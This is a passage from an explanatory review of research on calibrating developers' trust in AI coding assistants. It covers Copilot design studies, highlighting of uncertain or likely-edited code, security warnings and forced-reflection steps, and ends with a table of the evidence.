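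The study involved no developers, so it measures how much trust agents deserve rather than how much developers place in them. It covered only Python projects, many of them small. In ordinary use, a developer would probably notice some of the failures, and the agent might keep notes between conversations. But the more a developer trusts an agent because of how it handles single requests, the less likely she is to check for failures.

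### Showing developers how well the tool does

Better information might correct some of these mistakes. Wang and colleagues followed their interviews with a second study in which 12 other developers looked at designs for Copilot. All had used Copilot, and eight used it regularly. The designs were animated PowerPoint slides, so the developers could not try them on code.

One design was a dashboard showing how long a developer had used Copilot, what share of its suggestions they had accepted and which kinds they accepted most. It broke the figures down by file and compared them with the tool's confidence. Developers thought it would help them form realistic expectations. One said that seeing a figure for time saved would make them depend on Copilot more. That greater dependence would be an improvement only if the figure were right and the developer had been depending on Copilot too little.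 METR's trial is also a reason to base any figure for time saved on better evidence than a developer's own impression.

Others found the statistics hard to use. One said developers would have to work out which numbers showed causation rather than just correlation. Another pointed out that the dashboard described Copilot's performance, which they couldn't change, and wanted advice on using Copilot more efficiently. A third worried that employers would use the data to judge staff.

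A second set of designs showed the model's confidence through a score for the whole suggestion, highlights on uncertain parts of the code and a coloured sign for the model's familiarity with the kind of file. One developer would have used the highlights to decide which logic to review closely, but found the overall score less useful because even a suggestion with a 20% score might need only five lines changed. Another developer feared that people would accept high-scoring suggestions without thinking and reject good ones with low scores.

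The last set of designs gave developers more control. They could ask Copilot to act as a tutor or a prototyping tool, limit the length and timing of suggestions, or choose which files it should use. One developer liked the option to see only suggestions that had passed a security scan. Another said that trust depends on being able to set a boundary and have the tool stay within it. Developers later asked for something similar when they wanted agents to be bounded, observable and reversible. However, a developer who keeps adjusting which files Copilot uses may spend more time on the settings than the better suggestions save.

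Wang and colleagues conclude that the dashboard "proved to be effective" in helping developers form accurate expectations. The study can't support this, because nobody compared the developers' expectations with Copilot's performance before and after they saw the dashboard. It does help designers by showing, before they build anything, which information developers would find confusing.

### Other people's decisions inside the editor

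Cheng and colleagues used the same method in August 2022 to find out whether Copilot should show what other users had done. They presented slides to 11 developers who had all used Copilot (10 men and one woman). In one design, clicking on a suggestion showed how many other people had accepted, edited or rejected it, how often the code had passed later tests, and how many people had liked or shared it. Hovering over a number showed those people's job titles.

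Some developers thought this would speed up checking, especially in an unfamiliar language. One said they would "definitely have more trust" after seeing that 578 other people had received the same suggestion, though that number is not evidence that the suggestion works. The design's best evidence of correctness would have been the share of copies that passed later tests, but only if those tests covered what the new project needed.

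Developers also gave reasons the figures might mislead. One often experimented with Copilot and rejected suggestions they had never intended to keep, and these rejections would count against good code. Another thought a 90% rejection rate would be informative but a middling one would not. Several wanted to know why people had changed or rejected the code and whether those people had been working on a similar problem. Job titles were less helpful than experience with the task, although one developer would have been more confident in a suggested test if a senior test engineer had accepted it.

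The second design let users share short videos of Copilot at work. The editor would automatically record the moments before and after a suggestion, which would save people from preparing a post. Some developers expected to look at these videos when a suggestion surprised them, but others did not want to click through clips while programming. They preferred a screenshot and a one-sentence summary, and would rather use a separate website to learn about the tool in their free time. They also wanted protection against accidentally publishing passwords or their employer's code.

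These designs might increase the influence of community, one of the PICSE factors, but the 11 developers could not tell from the slides whether that would lead them to better code. No one measured how much time the pop-up windows would take.

### Highlights, explanations and warnings

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested two kinds of highlighting in AI-generated code in a controlled experiment with 30 programmers. One kind marked the tokens, or small pieces of text, to which the model had assigned the lowest probability as it wrote the code. The other marked the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit.

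Highlighting likely edits helped programmers work faster and make more targeted changes, and they preferred it. Highlighting improbable tokens was no better than having no highlights. This makes sense, because a model can assign a low probability to a token that doesn't matter. The variable name *total* might be highlighted because *sum* was about as probable, even though either would do, while a tax rate that is five years out of date would not be highlighted if the model gave it a high probability.

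The programmers' edits were targeted, which suggests that the better highlights helped them find what needed changing. The highlights also saved time. They could still do harm if people stopped reading the code around them. To test this, researchers would need to include errors that the highlights miss and count how many programmers catch them.

The evidence that explanations help trust match reliability is weaker. Twelve of the developers in the Gemini experiment said Gemini's explanations made them trust its suggestions. One trusted the code because Gemini had explained it properly and added comments, but elsewhere described an explanation of security code as unconvincing. Good explanations can help a developer check code, but a model can also explain wrong code fluently. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments outside programming in which explanations could make people rely more on AI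 advice whether or not it was right.

In programming, the simplest explanation is a comment in the code. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) studied comments by giving programmers AI-generated JavaScript and measuring how much of it they used in the code they submitted. This measures reliance better than asking programmers what they intended to do but, like an acceptance rate, it doesn't show whether they kept the correct parts and changed the wrong ones.

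Security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure code in an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, as summarised by Bappy and colleagues. The developers received altered ChatGPT answers containing insecure code. Many trusted the answers, including suggestions to protect passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

The code was faulty, as in the small experiment on labelling AI-written code, so more suspicion could only help. A fair test would also show the warnings with secure code and count how often developers rejected that code or spent time rewriting it. Warnings on every suggestion would probably also lose their effect, much as people in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing dozens of permission requests.

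### Making people think first

Another approach is to slow people down before they accept an AI's answer. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick decision and requires deliberate thought, such as a checklist in aviation or a time-out before a medical diagnosis. With AI, a person might have to give their own answer before seeing the model's, wait for the model's answer to appear, or write down why it could be wrong.

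Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such steps in 2021 with 199 people who made decisions with AI advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that the steps reduced but did not eliminate overreliance, while explanations did not reduce it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, notes that people in this earlier work often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also make the task harder or lower people's trust in the tool.

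None of this was tested on programmers, but the idea is easy to apply to code review. Before seeing an agent's code for refunds, a reviewer could write down what refund a customer should get on an order with a 100% discount. If the code gives a different answer, either the code is wrong or the reviewer has misunderstood something. By contrast, a box labelled "Have you checked this change carefully?" takes only a click. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to fill in such boxes with meaningless text. It adds that a forced step can backfire if the deadline stays the same, because it takes time reviewers need for the most serious cases.

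In a hypothetical example, a reviewer gets 20 changes a week, two of which contain a serious fault, and she normally misses one of the two. A forced step takes three minutes per change and would reveal half of the faults she now misses. She would spend an extra hour a week and catch one more fault every two weeks, which is two hours per extra fault. That would be well worth the time for code that handles payments, but not for a prototype. The example assumes that the step never leads her to reject sound code, which would be a further drawback.

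### Designs tested on behaviour and designs tested on opinion

The table separates what people did with a design from what they said about it.

| Design | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighting likely edits | Behaviour of 30 programmers | Faster work and more targeted edits |
| Highlighting improbable tokens | Behaviour of the same programmers | No benefit |
| Security prompts and guidelines | Behaviour of developers given insecure code | Less insecure code used |
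| Forced thinking | Behaviour of 199 people outside programming | Less overreliance, but more effort and frustration |
| Personal dashboard, confidence scores and controls | Opinions of 12 developers | Mostly favourable, with doubts about interpretation and effort |
| Other users' decisions, votes and videos | Opinions of 11 developers | Mostly favourable, with doubts about relevance, distraction and privacy |

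None of the experiments in the table shows that a design helped programmers both accept more correct code and reject more wrong code. The highlighting study comes closest, because its better-targeted edits suggest that programmers left more of the correct code alone. The experiment on security prompts covers only whether programmers rejected bad code.

A developer in Wang's study expected highlights on low-confidence code to show where to review the logic. But the experiment with 30 programmers tested similar highlights, based on the model's own probabilities, and they gave no benefit.
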